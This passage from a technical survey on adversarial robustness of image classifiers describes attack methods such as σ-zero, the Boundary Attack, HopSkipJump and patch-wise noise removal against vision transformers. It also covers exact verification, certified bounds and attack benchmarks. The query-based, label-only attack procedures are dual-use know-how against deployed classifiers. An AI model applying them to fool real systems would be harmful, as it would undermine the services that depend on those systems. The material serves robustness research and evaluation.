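Used alone, the smooth sum leads to tiny changes in every input value, which maximizes the true count. σ-zero therefore sets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the network misclassifies the image, and falls otherwise.

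On a standard ImageNet ResNet-18, σ-zero changed a median of 5 input values out of about 150,000, and FMN changed 12. The Brendel–Bethge attack changed 7 but took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. On one adversarially trained ImageNet model, the medians were 23 for σ-zero, 58 for FMN and 31 for Brendel–Bethge. FMN's excess over σ-zero varied from model to model, much as DeepFool's does under ℓ2.

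Each input value is one colour channel of one pixel, so five values may belong to as few as two pixels. Cinà and colleagues also use the true-label version of the problem, so a model's errors on unperturbed images lower its median. This may partly explain why another ImageNet model, trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, had a median of only 3. Still, that figure suggests ℓ∞ training gives little protection against a few large changes.

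### Why an ℓ1 limit favours concentrated changes

Limiting the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, also tends to produce sparse perturbations. In a linear classifier, changing any input value by s uses up s of the allowed total and shifts the score by s times the size of that value's weight. The best strategy is to change only the value with the largest weight, and to move on to the next only when the first reaches the end of its valid range. An ℓ2 limit favors spreading the changes out because large changes use up disproportionately more of it.

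Suppose the four largest weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the changes to the input can total at most 0.8. Changing only the first value by 0.8 shifts the score by 3.2. If no value may change by more than 0.2, the change has to be spread across all four values and shifts the score by only 2.0. But if all four weights were between 3.9 and 4, the cap would reduce the shift only slightly.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much such a cap matters for real networks. They allowed a total change of 4 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and a total change of 20 on ImageNet. They also capped the change to any single input value, at levels from 64/255 down to 2/255. The three attacks were APGD and SLIDE, which work within a fixed budget, and FMN. Running each attack on two standard networks per dataset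 gave 18 settings.

For each setting, they chose the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. All the chosen caps were between 2/255, the lowest level they tried, and 32/255. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the median peak change fell by 80%. The 97% is high partly because the selection rule excludes anything below 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative.

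The table shows the ImageNet results for a budget of 20. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches, encodes each patch separately and then relates the patches to one another. Success is the share of correctly classified images whose predicted class the attack changed.

| Attack | ResNet-50: uncapped success | Chosen cap | ViT-B/16: uncapped success | Chosen cap |
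|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 89.0% | 4/255 | 63.5% | 4/255 |
| SLIDE | 86.3% | 8/255 | 71.1% | 8/255 |
| FMN | 89.7% | 8/255 | 76.0% | 16/255 |

The cap spread the perturbation over more input values even when the total change was the same. Shirian and colleagues reran APGD on ResNet-50 without the cap, allowing each image the same total change as its capped perturbation had used. The median peak change was 0.457 without the cap and 0.016 with it. They also computed an effective number of changed values, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when exactly k values change, all by the same amount. It was 215 without the cap and 1,770 with it. Apparently these networks have many input values that are nearly as useful to an attacker as the best few.

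The attack has to apply the cap during its search, because trimming a finished perturbation removes change that could have been made elsewhere. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a cap of 16/255, FMN had a success rate of 4% when the perturbation was trimmed afterward and 92% when the cap was applied during the search.

The transformer, ViT-B/16, looks harder to attack than ResNet-50 partly because the search misses perturbations that would succeed. Adding a cap of 32/255 raised APGD's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 63.5% to 78.75%. Every perturbation that satisfies the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of the images. The effect was smaller on ResNet-50, where APGD succeeded on 88.7% of 700 images without a cap and 92.7% with a cap of 64/255. Using five runs instead of one reduced that gap from four percentage points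 to two.

Results on adversarially trained models were less uniform. Even without a cap, APGD succeeded on only 9% to 29% of images. It could keep 95% of that success with a cap of 32/255 on a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1 perturbations, and with a cap of 64/255 on one trained against three norms at once. On two networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, no cap was loose enough to do this. ℓ∞ training would explain this if it teaches a model to withstand small changes everywhere but not large changes in a few places. But that can't be the whole explanation, because SLIDE lost nothing on the same ImageNet network with a cap of 4/255. SLIDE's results are harder to interpret, though, because its capped version also used a different method to stay within the ℓ1 budget.

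### The Boundary Attack's random walk

Many deployed classifiers return only a class, so an attacker who submits an image learns only which side of the decision boundary it lies on. Small changes to the image are informative only near the boundary, because elsewhere the class stays the same. A clear advantage of label-only attacks for measuring distances is that masked gradients don't distort the results.

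Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective attack of this kind for deep networks and ImageNet-sized images. Their Boundary Attack starts far away, at an image of random pixels that the network assigns to a different class than the original. It then works its way back towards the original, always staying on the wrong side of the boundary:

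1. Take a random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original image.
2. If the network still misclassifies the result, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new point if the network misclassifies it too. Otherwise, return to the previous point.

The attack adjusts both step lengths as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the boundary is too curved for steps of that length, and the attack shortens them. It also shortens the inward steps when too few succeed, and it has converged when they shrink to almost nothing.

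The Boundary Attack's perturbations were competitive in size with those of gradient attacks. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, its median ℓ2 perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than Carlini–Wagner's. On MNIST, it was 28% larger than Carlini–Wagner's. But the attack needed far more computation. On ResNet-50 it used about 1.2 million forward passes per image, while DeepFool used 7 forward and 37 backward passes and Carlini–Wagner used 16,000 of each.

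Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on networks trained with defensive distillation, the defence that had made gradients vanish. The attack's perturbations were 8% longer than on the undefended network for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10. This supports Carlini and Wagner's finding that distillation had moved the boundary much less than the failed gradient attacks suggested.

A random walk can still end at a perturbation that isn't the shortest. Ten runs on the same image converged to two different perturbations. The two were about equally long, but the method doesn't guarantee that.

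### HopSkipJump: estimating a gradient from labels

When a step fails, the Boundary Attack discards it, even though the failure is also evidence of where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used failed and successful steps alike to estimate the direction of the boundary. Their attack repeats a cycle:

1. Run a binary search along the line between the current misclassified image and the original, to find a point x very close to the boundary.
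2. Query the model at B points around x, each a tiny distance r away in a random direction u_b, and compute (1/B) Σ φ(x + r·u_b) u_b, where φ is +1 if the network misclassifies the point and −1 if not.
3. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until it ends on the misclassified side. Then start again.

The average in the second step approximates the boundary's normal. Suppose the misclassified side lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the attack tries one step right, one up, one left and one down. The first two cause misclassification and count as they are. The other two don't, so they count in reverse, as right and up. The average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 8 degrees off the true direction. The attack also subtracts the average of φ from each value of φ, which reduces the noise when x is slightly off the boundary and most probes land on the same side.

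The estimate gets much worse in high dimensions. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimate from B probes and the true normal is roughly √(2B/(πd)), as long as B is much smaller than d. With the 100 probes of the first cycle, this gives almost 0.3 for MNIST but only 0.02 for ImageNet. A step along the ImageNet estimate is almost parallel to the boundary, though its small component along the normal is still far more reliable than that of a random guess. The attack increases the number of probes as it proceeds.

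Chen and colleagues proved that with exact gradients, two classes and suitable step sizes, the cycle converges to a point where the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. As with SuperDeepFool, this point is not necessarily the nearest one on the boundary.

### Removing noise patch by patch

Label-only attacks usually start with noise spread over the whole image, and vision transformers tend to need more of it than convolutional networks. In *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022), the starting noise had a median length of 96 for ViT-S/16, a small transformer, and 59 for ResNet-101, a convolutional network.

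Much of that noise is unnecessary. An attacker can remove all of it from some patches of the image without restoring the correct answer, but hardly any from others. Shi and colleagues found that patches varied much more in this way for a transformer with some convolutional layers than for ResNet-101, and they attributed the difference to the transformer encoding each patch separately. The Boundary Attack shrinks the noise at about the same rate everywhere, so its steps fail as soon as one sensitive patch loses too much, and the unnecessary noise in the other patches remains.

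Patch-wise adversarial removal (PAR) deletes that noise first. It divides the image into patches of 56 × 56 pixels and removes all the noise from the noisiest patch. If the network still misclassifies the image, PAR keeps the change; otherwise it restores the noise and marks the patch as sensitive. When it has tried all the patches, it halves their size and starts again, down to 7 × 7 pixels. PAR works even if the attacker doesn't know the transformer's own patch size.

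A 224 × 224 image has sixteen patches of 56 × 56. If they all hold equal amounts of noise and the noise in twelve of them is unnecessary, sixteen queries are enough to halve the length of the perturbation. A full run on ViT-S/16 took about 250 queries, after which another attack can continue from the result.

At an equal query limit, running PAR first reduced HopSkipJump's median distance on ViT-S/16 from 65.8 to 14.6 and the Boundary Attack's from 21.5 to 11.1. On ResNet-101, which is not a transformer, PAR reduced the medians by similar proportions, from 35.1 to 8.9 for HopSkipJump and from 16.3 to 7.3 for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack beat HopSkipJump on both networks here, whereas Chen and colleagues had found HopSkipJump far better at small query counts. The two teams used different starting noise, networks and images, and it is hard to tell which of these made the difference.

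Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, criticised PAR because it can only keep or erase the noise in a patch, not partly reduce it. Their attack, AdvViT, changes only 9 low-frequency components of the 256 per colour in each 16 × 16 patch, so it has far fewer dimensions to search. On 100 images and the small transformer DeiT-T, the stronger version of AdvViT reached a median distance of 2.2, compared with 10.6 for PAR without a second attack.

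Zhou and colleagues concluded that transformers are not always more robust than convolutional networks, because their attack succeeded more often on four of six transformers than on ResNet-50. But their attack worked poorly on ResNet-50, where it found a median distance of 4.4 and an older method found 2.5. If we compare the smallest median distance that any of their eight attacks found for each model, five of the six transformers are still farther from the boundary than ResNet-50, and DeiT-T is slightly closer.

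### What query counts mean for distance estimates

A label-only attack produces a shorter perturbation the longer it runs, so its distances mean little without the number of queries. Chen and colleagues measured median ℓ2 distances after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries per image:

| Data and network | Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
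| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump had nearly levelled off by 5,000 queries on MNIST but had not converged after 25,000 on ImageNet. Gradient attacks have since found medians of about 0.1 on an ImageNet ResNet-50. The images were different, but this suggests that 0.84 is several times too long.

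Stopping early also distorts comparisons between networks. After 1,000 HopSkipJump queries, the ImageNet median is 17 times the CIFAR-10 median, but after 20,000 it is only 6.5 times as large.

Newer attacks try to use fewer queries. Several use ray search, which picks a direction from the original image, uses binary search to find how far along it the class changes, and adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) speeds up the adjustment. It also offers a version guided by surrogate models, which are other networks whose gradients the attacker can compute. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) uses surrogates as well. *GuidedRay* (2026) focuses on finding good directions for targeted attacks, which are much harder than untargeted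 ones with labels alone. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95 for a chosen target class, compared with 0.84 for any wrong class.

Comparing outliers with ordinary inputs at equal query counts may be unfair. If a network is more confident about ordinary images, they will probably need more noise before the first misclassification, so the search starts farther from the original image and more unnecessary noise remains when the queries run out. Ordinary images would then look more robust than they are. Surrogates could add another bias if they resemble the target model more closely on ordinary images than on outliers, because they would then guide the search better on ordinary images. Running the search until the distances in both groups stop falling would remove most of the first bias and probably some of the second, but on ImageNet-sized images that can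 take far more than 25,000 queries per image.

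## How close attacks come to the true minimum

An attack's output doesn't show how far its perturbation exceeds the true minimum. For small networks, researchers can measure the excess by computing the exact minimum with a solver. For larger networks, they prove or estimate a lower bound on the minimum, or compare many attacks with one another.

### Exact distances for small networks

Exact methods work on networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is linear as long as no ReLU switches between the two cases. Within one such linear region, standard software can quickly find the closest point that the network assigns to another class. But a network with 72 ReLUs can have up to 2⁷², or almost five sextillion, such regions. The full problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance efficiently.

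Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation by combining binary search with Reluplex, a constraint solver that either finds an adversarial example within a given distance or proves that none exists. If the Carlini–Wagner attack finds a perturbation of size 0.042, for example, the solver checks whether one of size 0.021 or less exists. If not, the minimum lies between the two values, and the next check is at 0.0315. The search stops when the interval is narrower than 0.001.

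They tested an MNIST network with 24 ReLUs in each of three layers, and an adversarially trained version of it. For ten images and nine target classes per image, they compared the attack's distance with the exact minimum. The table covers only the searches that finished in time.

| Network and norm | Searches finished, of 90 | Attack's mean distance | Exact mean distance | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
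| Standard, ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| Standard, ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 35% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6% |

The 35% gap comes from only six searches, too few to conclude much. The other gaps are encouraging, but the finished searches aren't a random sample. On the standard network under ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the finished searches and 0.063 for all 90, so the solver tended to finish where the boundary was close. The gap could be larger for the searches that didn't finish.

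In many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's. When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for the same image's other target classes too. For one image of a 9, the exact perturbations were 21% to 47% smaller. The gradient at such an image first led the attack away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting the attack a small step toward that example fixed this, but starting from random points didn't help much.

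This clustering is a bigger problem for the question about outliers than the average gap is. If it affects unusual and typical images differently, trying more target classes won't remove the bias.

Comparisons between the two networks were more reliable. In the 35 cases the solver finished for both, adversarial training raised the mean ℓ∞ distance by a factor of 4.2 according to the solver and 4.3 according to the attack. The solver also proved that training had brought the boundary closer in seven of those cases, by 13% on average.

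### What limits exact verification

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole problem as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear optimisation in which some variables have to be whole numbers. Suppose a ReLU's input x is known to lie between l and u. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a),

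where a is a switch that must be 0 or 1. Let l = −1 and u = 3. With a = 1, the last condition becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x. With a = 0, the third condition forces y = 0. The solver chooses the pixels and the switches together so as to minimise the perturbation.

A ReLU needs no switch if l and u show that its input is always positive or always negative. Limiting the size of the perturbation settles most ReLUs in this way, and solving time depends much more on how many remain unsettled than on the size of the network. On one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 remained unsettled for ℓ∞ perturbations up to 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. Another network with the same architecture but different training had 546 unsettled ReLUs, and the solver took 136 seconds.

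The largest network in the study had 107,496 ReLUs, all but about 1,900 of which could be fixed as active or inactive before solving. The solver took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on average and reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of them. On an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, it ran out of time on 16% of the images, partly because it could not rule out any of the nine rival classes in advance, compared with about seven on the large network.

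However, the large network is not a typical classifier. It was trained for provable robustness, and it misclassified 73% of the unperturbed test images. These figures are also old, so they are a better guide to what makes exact minima hard to compute than to what is feasible today. Still, when Scionis and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models in 2026, they used the best result from any attack as their reference, not the exact minimum.

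Tjeng and colleagues also measured how often an attack fails when an adversarial example exists. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and moves back within the budget if a step exceeds it. The table shows four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained to withstand a different ℓ∞ budget. For all four, the solver determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the budget. The last column, computed from the other three, gives the share that PGD missed among correctly classified images that have such an example.

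| Budget ε | Error without perturbation | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 43% |

PGD nearly always succeeded on images whose exact distance was well below the budget, and failed most often on those just below it. This is unsurprising because few starting points lead PGD to an adversarial region that barely overlaps the allowed set. A fixed-budget attack can therefore exaggerate a real difference in sensitivity between outliers and typical images. If the exact distance is half the budget for outliers and 95% of it for typical images, all of them are vulnerable, but the attack will miss more of the typical ones.

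### Certified lower bounds

A faster calculation can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the class, without finding the minimum. One way is to let the switch a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This is much easier to solve but also allows outputs that the network can't produce. With l = −1 and u = 3, for example, an input of 0 may give an output of up to 0.75 (at a = 0.25), whereas the real ReLU gives 0. If no perturbation below the chosen size causes a misclassification in this relaxed problem, none does in the real network. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

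Interval arithmetic is faster still. It computes a range for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer, as if the units in that layer could vary independently. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. These overestimates build up from layer to layer.

As a result, certified bounds can be far too low. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ bound was on average less than half the exact distance. For example, an input whose true distance is 0.10 might have an attack distance of 0.11 and a certified bound of 0.05. The bounds are tighter on networks trained for the certification method used, so a network can have a higher bound because it is easier to analyse, even if its boundary is no farther away.

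### CLEVER

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on an input's distance to the decision boundary and takes little enough computation to use on ImageNet networks. If the gap between the predicted class's logit and a rival's is g, and the gap can't shrink by more than L per unit of distance, then the input must move at least g/L to close it. Here L is the local Lipschitz constant, the largest norm of the difference between the two logits' gradients anywhere within a radius R of the input. The lower bound is the smallest g/L over all rival classes, or R if that is smaller.

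DeepFool uses the same ratio as the lower bound, but with the gradient at a single point. For a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of norm 4 at the input, its first estimate is 2/4 = 0.5. If the norm rises to 5 somewhere nearby, the lower bound is 2/5 = 0.4.

Finding the true maximum is impractical for a large network, so CLEVER computes gradients at random points near the input and extrapolates from the largest norms. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of such methods, describes the extrapolation as estimating the right end-point of a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the maxima of bounded quantities. Weng and colleagues reported that the scores agreed well with the distances that strong attacks found.

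But an estimated lower bound can be too high. If the samples in the example suggest a maximum norm of 4 but the true maximum is 5, CLEVER gives 0.5, while the boundary could be at 0.45. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed an extreme case by adding a step before an ordinary network that rounded each pixel up to the next of 255 levels. The network classified images much as before, but its gradient was zero almost everywhere. The gradient norms CLEVER samples would all be zero, and its score would make a vulnerable network look extremely robust.

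The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which satisfies the theory. He could make the chance of sampling a ramp as small as he liked by narrowing the ramps. He also pointed out that computers store numbers with limited precision, so every function they compute is either constant or has jumps. The CLEVER score does not indicate when this has affected it. CLEVER is useful as a second estimate alongside an attack's, but gradient masking inflates both estimates.

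### Estimates with a provable error

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, obtained both bounds from one calculation. Their method computes the gradient once, at the input, and follows that direction in a straight line until the class changes, at some distance t. The boundary distance d can't be greater than t. They proved that, close enough to a smooth boundary, it also can't be much smaller:

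t/ρ < d ≤ t,

for any chosen ρ between √2 and 2. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but applies to fewer inputs. Their preferred value is about 1.46, for which t = 0.3 would put d between 0.21 and 0.3.

"Close enough" depends on how sharply the boundary curves. For ρ = 1.46, the guaranteed radius works out at about

0.135 × (smallest gradient norm near the boundary) / (largest second derivative there).

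For a linear classifier, the second derivative is zero, so the guaranteed radius is infinite. For the curved classifier from the discussion of DeepFool, with score 1 − x₁x₂, the gradient from (0, 1) leads to the boundary at t = 1, so the formula puts d between 0.68 and 1. The true distance, 0.82, is in that range, but the theorem doesn't cover this point because the guaranteed radius is at most 0.19.

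Computing the radius for a real network would require knowing every point where the gradient vanishes, so Brau and colleagues estimated it by comparing t with the distance found by a slow penalty-based search, which they treated as the true distance. Known attacks limited to perturbations smaller than t/ρ then failed on inputs within the estimated radius. This is good evidence for the method, but the search is itself an attack that uses gradient descent, and the distances it finds may be too long. The guarantee for a real network therefore depends partly on the accuracy of that attack.

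*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) searches a grid of inputs for the closest one with a different class. If the Lipschitz constants are known and the grid is fine enough, the distance found exceeds the true minimum by at most half the grid spacing. The number of grid points makes the search difficult, since even two values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations for an MNIST image.

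### AttackBench and the optimality index

For the networks that most studies use, the practical reference is the smallest successful perturbation found by any of many attacks. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks under equal conditions. Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. The software counts the queries itself, stops the attack at the limit, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation, even if the attack would have returned a larger one. For attacks that work within a fixed limit on perturbation size, it searches for the smallest limit at which they succeed.

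The best-known distance of an image is the shortest that any attack found. An attack's score, which Scionis and colleagues later named the Attack Optimality Index, compares areas under robustness curves:

(A₀·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀·ε₀ − area under the best-known curve).

A₀ is the accuracy without perturbation, and ε₀ is the budget at which the best-known curve reaches zero. Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀.

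For example, three correctly classified images might have best-known distances of 1, 2 and 3, while an attack finds distances of 1, 2.5 and 4. The starting accuracy A₀ is 1 and ε₀ is 3, so A₀·ε₀ is 3. The area under each accuracy curve up to ε₀ equals the mean distance, counting any distance above ε₀ as ε₀. The best-known area is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2, and the attack's area is (1 + 2.5 + 3)/3 ≈ 2.17. The index is (3 − 2.17)/(3 − 2) ≈ 0.83.

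The third image doesn't affect this result, because it counts as 3 whether the attack finds a distance of 3 or 4 or fails. A single very robust image can also raise the index despite errors on the others. If the third image's best-known distance were 10 and the attack found 11, the index would rise to 0.97, although the attack would still overestimate the second image's distance by 25%. An index of 99% therefore doesn't mean that distances are within 1% of the best known.

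No attack in AttackBench reached 100%. On CIFAR-10, the best attack for each norm averaged 98.4% for ℓ0 (σ-zero), 93.2% for ℓ1 (PDPGD), 92.9% for ℓ2 (DDN) and 97.6% for ℓ∞ (a version of APGD, which is PGD with automatic step sizes). Nearly all the top attacks rescale the gradient, as DDN does, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size.

The choice of implementation mattered more than the choice among good attacks. Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 91%, while the version in a popular library scored 26%. The library's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try small perturbation budgets.

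### Ensembles of attacks

No single attack is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues looked for good ensembles of attacks. In July 2026 they reported results for 30 defended models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They built the ensembles using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13.

The construction starts with no attacks. Each step adds queries to whichever attack improves the average index most per added query, until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Extra runs from random starting points, or towards particular wrong classes, are also candidates for queries under the same rule.

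They also added a new attack, APGDmin, because APGD had done well under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ despite being a fixed-budget method. To find a distance, APGD must be rerun for each budget, whereas APGDmin needs only one run. It starts from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary and adjusts the budget after each success or failure, much as FMN does. In the largest ℓ1 ensemble, APGDmin received 9,000 of the 12,000 queries.

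Their main comparison was with AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench leaderboard of defended models. AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn at one fixed budget: two versions of APGD, FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients. The table gives results for the 13 held-out models. Its last two columns count the models on which the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, one column by the index and the other by accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget.

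| Norm | Mean index, 4,000 queries | Mean index, 12,000 queries | Index: matched or beat | Accuracy at one budget: matched or beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensembles' advantage is clearest under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at its usual budget, by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

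The comparison on the index somewhat favours the ensembles, partly because their attacks come from the same pool that defines the best-known distances. AutoAttack also doesn't produce distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. Where the real curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is.

As with the ImageNet models under ℓ∞, AutoAttack's ranking of the CIFAR-10 models under ℓ2 depended heavily on the budget, and 17 of the 20 moved by at least five places. To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues ranked each model by the area under its whole curve, relative to a hypothetical model that has, for each image, the longest distance of any model. The ranking still depends on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ came 13th under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2.

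### Why the best-known distance may not be the minimum

The index compares an attack with other attacks. Suppose the true distances in the three-image example were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, half the best-known distances. The attack would still score 0.83 on the index, but it would score only 0.33 against the true distances. A pool of weak attacks can produce high scores as easily as a pool of strong attacks.

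Adding attacks helps most when they fail on different images. The pool of Scionis and colleagues contains only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate models that mask their gradients. Exact results on small networks suggest a subtler problem. On some images, the Carlini–Wagner attack overestimated the minimum perturbation for most target classes, and random starting points helped little. If other gradient-based attacks fail on the same images, the smallest perturbation any of them finds will also be too large. Croce and Hein found in 2019 that the attacks of the time sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum.

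This also limits comparisons between two models. Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for testing a new defence. If its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, they would reject the defence as less robust, because more queries can only lower its curve further. But the established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a better attack might lower it by more than it lowers the new defence's curve. The shortcut correctly predicts the full benchmark's result, but it doesn't prove which model's boundary is farther from the inputs.

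### Rounding at the boundary

Even an exact minimum is slightly uncertain in practice, because computers round after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) add many numbers in parallel, often in an order that changes from run to run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* that a different order alone can change the predicted class of an unaltered input near the boundary.

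They tested a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, at points exactly on its boundary. The score should have been zero, but it varied by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction depending on the order of addition, and by 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ over 1,000 repeated runs on a GPU. The class stopped changing once they had moved the input 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ from the boundary. They could push inputs within that range towards a chosen class at least 83% of the time by running a second program of a carefully chosen size on the same GPU.

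By one estimate, ignoring such effects can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. That estimate is based mainly on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. For image classifiers, a shift of a few billionths is negligible next to typical ℓ2 distances of about 0.1. The range is wider at lower precision, but an attack can allow for it by stepping slightly past the boundary.

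Saving the perturbed image has a much larger effect. Brau and colleagues note that an image file also requires whole-number brightness levels, a condition that they and most others leave out. SuperDeepFool found a median ℓ2 distance of 0.09 on a CIFAR-10 network, which corresponds to a typical change of 0.0016 in each of the 3,072 input values. That is less than half a brightness step, so rounding would remove most of the perturbation when the image was saved.

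## Measured distances in convolutional networks, transformers and other models

Most of the ℓ2 distances of about 0.1 found for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classifiers were measured on convolutional networks with ordinary training. When vision transformers matched those networks in accuracy, around 2020, researchers asked whether the transformers' decision boundaries were also farther from the inputs. Their first results conflicted, largely because the studies used different training data, attacks and perturbation sizes.

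A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each unit in an early layer responds to a few neighbouring pixels, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, usually of 16 × 16 pixels. In every layer, a step called self-attention computes how much each patch draws on every other patch, so opposite corners of the image can affect each other in the first layer. Hybrid models combine convolutions with self-attention.

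### The comparisons of 2021

Most early studies ran fixed-budget ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet models that had not been adversarially trained. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) tested published models on 1,000 images with two such attacks, a 40-step PGD and AutoAttack. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step.

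| Model | Type | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% |
| Swin-S | transformer with attention inside local windows | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional, with features borrowed from transformers | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |
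| ResNet-18 | convolutional | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% |

Under AutoAttack, the two plain transformers correctly classify roughly three times as many images as the ResNets. Swin-S looks clearly more robust than the ResNets under PGD but less robust under AutoAttack, because PGD missed far more of its vulnerable images (32% of all images, against 7% for ViT-S/16).

The transformers' lead also disappears as the allowed perturbation grows. At 0.003, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of ViT-S/16 to 6% and that of the ResNets to less than 1%, and at 0.01 hardly any model classified anything correctly. In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) allowed 0.062 on ImageNet and found that APGD and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack reduced every model's accuracy to 0%. They concluded that transformers offer no additional security. This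 is compatible with the results of Shao and colleagues, because the boundary can be several times farther from the input in one model than in another and still be well within 0.062 in both.

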